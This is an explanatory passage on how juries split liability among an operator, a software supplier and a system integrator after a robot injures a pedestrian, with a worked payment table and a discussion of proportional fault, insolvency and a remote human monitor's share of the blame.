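Suppose a jury gives the operator 60% of the fault, for the speed, and the supplier 40%, for the swerve. It then learns that a third firm, which combined the two programs, ignored a warning that they were unsafe together. The jury gives this firm 20% and reduces the other shares in proportion.

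| Party | Pays before the third firm is included | Pays afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | £54,000 | £43,200 |
| Supplier | £36,000 | £28,800 |
| Firm that combined the programs | – | £18,000 |

The operator saves £10,800, although its planner drove just as fast as before. California's AB 316 leaves defendants free to raise another party's fault. The third firm's fault is a good reason for the operator to pay less, but it doesn't justify judging the operator less harshly.

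Percentages matter even more when a liable party cannot pay. If each firm owes only its own share and the supplier is bankrupt, the pedestrian loses £28,800. If the law lets the pedestrian collect the full amount from either of two liable firms, as it can for two employers, the operator has to cover the supplier's share. In *Benavides*, if the compensatory awards are only Tesla's share, the victims would have to recover the other $86 million or so from McGee, an amount few drivers could pay.

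No formula produces the 60% and 40%. A Shapley value would give each firm half, whether the supplier was slightly careless or hid a known danger. Juries therefore have to compare how far each party fell below the standard required of it. They would do better to judge each party's conduct separately before discussing percentages, because otherwise one party's bad behaviour can make another's look acceptable.

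The jury could also check whether it is treating people and machines differently. Suppose the operator employed a remote monitor, and at 2.0 seconds her screen showed a button to approve the swerve but none to brake. She pressed "approve", and the robot hit the pedestrian 1.1 seconds later. The jury could ask how it would judge a program that had sent the same approval with the same options. If it would ignore the program, it should not give the monitor a share of the blame merely because she is human. The operator's share should reflect its decision to put her in front of that screen.
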